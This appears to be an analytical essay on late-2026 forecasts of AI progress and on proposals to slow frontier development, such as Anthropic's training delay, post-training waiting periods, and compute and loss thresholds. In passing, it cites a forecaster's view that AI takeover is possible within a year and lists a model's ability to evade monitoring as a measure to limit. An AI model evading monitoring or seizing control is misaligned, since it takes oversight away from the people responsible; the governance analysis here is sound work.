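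That figure is low partly because the question compared two AI models. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 and already helped with research, so the uplift over working without AI must be larger. But Anthropic's acceleration began only in late 2025, so the comparison covers most of the relevant period. The survey was also at a different company. Like Tadepalli, I expect the true figure to be between 1.3 and 12, a range that includes both a minor contribution from AI and a dominant one.

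Google DeepMind's recent models are further evidence that better internal models are not the main cause of faster progress. The Gemini 4 models closed most of the gap in public models within about six months, but if internal models were the main cause, a company with weaker ones should fall further behind. Tadepalli concedes that a gap between the companies' unreleased models probably remains.

### The record so far

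Brain-based forecasts have done better than one might expect from such a crude method. If human-level AI arrives in the next few years, Kurzweil and Legg will have been nearly right almost three decades in advance. More detailed models mostly gave dates that were too late, because their builders underestimated how fast compute and algorithms would improve.

AI Futures Project has published forecasts often enough to show how they move. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. *Introducing AI 2027* described this as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", and the forecasters' own medians were later. Kokotajlo's have changed as follows:

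| Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

In December 2025, the new model's dates for full coding automation were three to five years later than the old model's, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before full automation. AI Futures Project said that improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence had. By April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median about a year and a half earlier, though for a different milestone.

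The AI 2027 scenario at first looked too fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had averaged about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate Lifland and Kokotajlo raised to about 75% in July. AI's measured contribution to research was much further behind, at only about 17% of the predicted pace, while data centre construction and benchmark scores were much closer to it.

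After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, a speedup that came five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this below 4%. In August, Kokotajlo had felt more confident because three methods agreed on when AI would automate coding, but the forecasters were still very surprised by the pace of research. If Tadepalli is right about experiment compute, though, AI contributed less and the model was less wrong.

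Forecasts of time horizons have been too long for some kinds of work and too short for others. According to Naam, the time horizons in *AI 2027* at 80% reliability were 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt admits that he underestimated time horizons on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check. He had expected them to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but they now seem to be about 20 times as long. He puts the shortfall on typical internal company work at only a factor of two or three, far less than Naam does.

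### Forecasts in November 2026

After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of predicting a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
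| Share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Staff's self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic. The earliest date also comes from unusual simulations. A 1.7-fold speed-up was very unlikely under the model, so the simulations the forecasters kept all had extreme settings, which naturally predict fast progress afterwards. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the predicted dates became later.

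Other forecasters responded to the same evidence in different ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collected several of their views:

| Forecaster | Date | View |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027; 35–65% chance before 2028 of AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Mowshowitz | 18 November | Somewhat less than 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |
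| Paul Christiano | Reported 18 November | Very rapid progress soon, with an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | Reported 18 November | Superintelligence by 2030 |
| Davidson | 18 November | Full automation of AI research sooner than expected; accelerating progress afterwards could go either way |
| Tadepalli | 22 November | Superintelligence in 2027 unlikely |

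Lifland and colleagues assume nobody deliberately slows development. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if companies made no effort to slow down and still had nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report, partly because they had ignored earlier signs.

Much of the remaining disagreement concerns what happens after AI has automated AI research. In the AI Futures Model, an AI that outperforms experts in every field is a further milestone on the same path. Tadepalli points out that many sceptics reject this step, because developers may need data from other fields that research on AI can't supply. METR's evidence from inside an AI company doesn't bear on that question. Davidson estimates that automating AI research would make AI progress two to three times as fast even without an intelligence explosion.

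## What delaying a single run would change

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, while smaller-scale research continued. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect its model weights (the parameter files a thief would need to copy a model) and to improve alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend). No security incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei was willing to extend it.

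The deletion test removes a run entirely. Anthropic's delay is a milder case, because the run will still happen.

### Six weeks late, two or three days lost

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's simulation of AI progress to estimate how much Anthropic delayed dangerous capabilities by postponing one run. The median estimate was only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If Anthropic had instead stopped all its work for six weeks, it would have reached each later milestone about six weeks late.

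A six-week delay has a small effect because most of the work behind a model happens outside its final run. During the delay, Anthropic's researchers can keep testing ideas on small models, with help from the AI they already have. Epoch AI estimates that the field's methods become three times as efficient each year, or about 13% more efficient every six weeks. The delayed model will therefore be slightly better than the one Anthropic would otherwise have trained, and by the following run the company will be almost where it would have been without the delay.

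What Anthropic does lose is the extra research that the new model would have done in those six weeks. Suppose current models make the company's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new model would raise that to 1.8. Anthropic then works at the lower speed for 42 days, which costs it

42 × (1.8 − 1.7) ÷ 1.8 ≈ 2.3 days

The speed of 1.7 is the AI Futures Project's estimate for Anthropic in November, while 1.8 is only an illustration. If the new model would have raised the speed to 2.2, the loss would be 9.5 days, still far less than six weeks. Anthropic could also recover some of the lost time by using the chips it had reserved for the training run to do experiments in the meantime.

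Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was talking about Anthropic's position in the race, so his view is compatible with Lifland's estimate. Six weeks is nearly as long as the 47 days between GPT-5.5 Pro and the next model to match it, so a delay of that length could lose a company its lead while hardly slowing the frontier as a whole. The delay may also be worth more than the two or three days of extra time suggest, because the new weights will be harder to steal from the start if Anthropic finishes its security work before they exist.

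Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, distinguishes a company that stops only its frontier runs from one that also stops small-scale research on capabilities. Stopping both should delay progress much more, by the reasoning above. Irving favours a conditional pause, in which the company moves its researchers to alignment and product work and resumes training if no one else pauses. The largest effect of such a pause might be to persuade rivals to stop too, which an estimate of the effect of one company's late run does not include.

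### Keeping a new model out of research

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposed a different kind of delay. A company could train a new model on schedule but would have to wait before using it to improve later models. Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier.

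Lifland simulated both versions. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's simulation to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people. The table's two middle columns show Lifland's medians, and the last column shows Gould and Bostock's results.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
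|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

A 14-day wait therefore delays full automation of AI research about five times as much as the six-week delay to a single run delays dangerous capabilities, although the wait is only a third as long. The late run deprives researchers of one better model for a limited time, whereas the waiting period applies to every new model, so researchers always work with an older one. That slows work on the next model, which then has to wait as well.

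The same wait also slows research more when AI is improving faster. If the research speed of new models doubles every year, a 60-day-old model works at 89% of the speed of the newest one. If it doubles every 60 days, the older model works at half the speed. This explains why the delays in the table grow towards the later milestones, which come after AI has taken over most of the research. It also gives some support to Amodei's comparison of the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, since the wait has a stronger effect as AI progress speeds up.

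Still, the delays are modest, because research continues with the best model that has finished its wait. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hoped that slowing down might give alignment work "even an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not delay progress that long. In their results, lengthening the wait from 14 days to 60 adds 89 days of delay. If longer waits kept adding delay at that rate, gaining one year would take a wait of about six months.

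*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers file with an auditor a fingerprint of each checkpoint (a saved copy of a model during or after training). Until a waiting period ended, the developer could continue training the checkpoint but otherwise use it only for safety testing. The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a company couldn't avoid the wait by splitting a large improvement into many small ones. The wait would start at 10 days and perhaps rise to 90. The post also mentions a stricter idea from the AI Futures Project, which would allow only models trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.

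In these simulations, a run affects the pace of progress mainly through the research its model later does, and its start date matters much less.

### How much depends on one simulation

Gould and Bostock's results don't independently confirm Lifland's, because both come from the same simulation. Lifland describes the figures for the 60- to 90-day wait as medians of very wide distributions. These figures also generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. If only Anthropic waits, a rival that doesn't could set the frontier instead.

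The simulation's forecasts also changed sharply between August and November 2026. Lifland and colleagues published the November update in a hurry and warned that it might contain modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change its main conclusions.

If Tadepalli is right that extra compute for experiments explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, AI contributes less to research than the simulation assumes. Keeping a new model out of research would then slow research less, so the waiting periods would achieve less than the table shows. A late run would also matter less, because its model would have contributed less to research. In the earlier example, if AI raised the pace only from 1.10 to 1.12, six weeks without the new model would delay research by less than a day.

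The estimate of two to three days would be much too low if researchers could learn important things only from very large runs. Some methods look useless at small scale, so a late run delays what a company can learn about them. If researchers learned nothing from small experiments, Anthropic would lose the full six weeks. That seems unlikely, since the company spends heavily on smaller experiments, but the need to test some methods at large scale is one reason to expect a larger effect than the simulation's median.

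### How soon others catch up

A delay at one company also changes less if others are close behind. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide the most public record of how fast followers catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long these models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the leading closed models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

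Other estimates of open models' lag are somewhat longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about four months on ECI and 4.4 months on METR's time horizons. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a larger gap in cybersecurity between the best open model, GLM-5.3, and the closed frontier. The lag therefore depends on the ability being measured, and the average may be a poor guide to the lag for the most dangerous abilities.

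The answer also depends on which benchmarks are used. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using the same benchmarks for models from different years, because every benchmark reflects the period when it was designed. They point out that hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, despite its fame, while the open models of mid-2026 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly.

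In Mozilla's fits, time horizons double every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, the 4.4-month gap would disappear in less than a year. But METR's more recent estimate for the frontier is a doubling every 3.6 months, so there is little reason to expect the gap to close. Mozilla also notes that the gap reopens with every release cycle, as new closed models come out.

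These lags probably understate how long the followers would need on their own. The lags are measured between public models, but the leading companies have better models that they haven't released. Followers also learn from the leaders' results and can train on the output of the leaders' models. If the leaders stopped, the followers would lose that help once they reached the frontier.

Even so, a gap of three to seven months gives one company or country little time to slow down alone. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably an international agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

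### Thresholds that count compute

Several governments have tied rules to the size of a training run. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes two examples. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 American executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

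Such thresholds are attractive because large runs need chips and electricity that a regulator can track, and a developer knows in advance whether its run will exceed the limit. But capable models don't always need such large runs. DeepSeek-R1 matched o1 on a mathematics competition with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, including the pretraining of its base model, which is 40% of the European threshold.

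Better methods make a fixed threshold less reliable every year. If they cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, a developer can match a 10²⁵-operation run from 2023 with about 4 × 10²³ operations in 2026. Frontier runs also keep growing, so the threshold covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities, but Caputo expected the compute threshold to matter more in practice because it is the only clear cutoff.

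Caputo wrote when many people thought pretraining had stopped improving. OpenAI's pretraining losses have since shown otherwise, so the case for watching large runs is stronger than it looked in early 2025. Caputo's criticism still applies to gains from RL and better methods.

A rule about final runs also covers only a small part of the compute that goes into research. Lifland would rather cap the total compute a company uses for AI research than block individual models above some level of capability. The revoked American order took a step in that direction by also covering data centres with a capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100 chips, whatever their use.

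### Limits based on loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed basing shared safety standards on loss. As Kaplan summarises the idea, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone.

If a better method produces the same base model with a tenth of the compute, the model could fall below a compute threshold, but its loss would be the same, so a limit on loss would still apply. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz prefers loss to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Kaplan says researchers can also use loss to forecast how strong a base model will be, so a company could often tell before a run whether it would cross the limit.

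Kaplan nevertheless has three objections, in oaoage's summary. First, loss doesn't reflect what RL adds. Second, a developer can change the figure by choosing a different training setup or test format. Third, limiting only pretraining would push companies towards RL. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

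Ivanov found that open models still improved about half as fast at a fixed loss, which suggests how much progress would continue under such a limit. If the same is true of closed models, a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. At the rates Ivanov measured, a gain of 10 ECI points would take about 17 months instead of 9. Over two years, progress would fall about a year behind, or between 6 and 16 months given the uncertainty in Ivanov's estimate.

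That would be a longer delay than Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait, but the two figures come from very different methods. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would hold under a real limit, where companies would put all their effort into RL and longer reasoning and might find more gains there than before. But RL might also run out of easy gains if the base model never improved, and the slowdown would then be larger than Ivanov's upper limit.

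As a rough comparison, the ECI of OpenAI's models rose by about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while their loss hardly changed. That was slightly faster than the frontier had been moving before 2024. Part of the gain came from the first large increase in RL, which a company can make only once, so a limit that started now might slow progress more than this comparison suggests.

Comparing losses between companies looks like an easier problem to solve. Ivanov tested models from different developers on the same new texts and corrected for differences in their tokenizers. The main result barely changed whether the texts were code, web pages or a mixture. An outside evaluator with access to closed base models could do the same, though a developer might still find ways to make its loss look worse than it is.

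Anthropic would combine several measures. oaoage lists overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last comes closest to what matters in the simulations, but it is also the hardest to measure, as the wide range of uplift estimates shows.

### When a postponed run comes back larger

A company that stops large runs but continues its research builds up methods it hasn't yet used at full scale. annawang calls this an algorithmic overhang and cites it as a reason to restrict how companies use new models instead of blocking the next stage of training. Blocking training would also encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

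The overhang from a six-week delay is small. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the postponed run would have about 37% more of it than the original. METR estimated Anthropic's recent pace at about 29 AECI points a year. At that rate, six weeks of progress is a little over 3 points, roughly the margin of error in a score near the frontier.

A delay of a year would be more serious. If the company kept adding chips and improving its methods, its next run could have 15 times as much effective compute as the postponed one. The new model might not be above the old trend, but its developers would face a year of progress in one step, without intermediate models on which to test their safety methods. OpenAI may have gone through something similar by accident, if gw is right that the sudden fall in its loss in 2026 came from two years of unused research.

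The company could reduce this risk by also pausing small-scale capability research, as in Irving's broader version, or by scaling up its runs gradually when it resumed. Gradual scaling would be hard to maintain while a competitor was three months behind.
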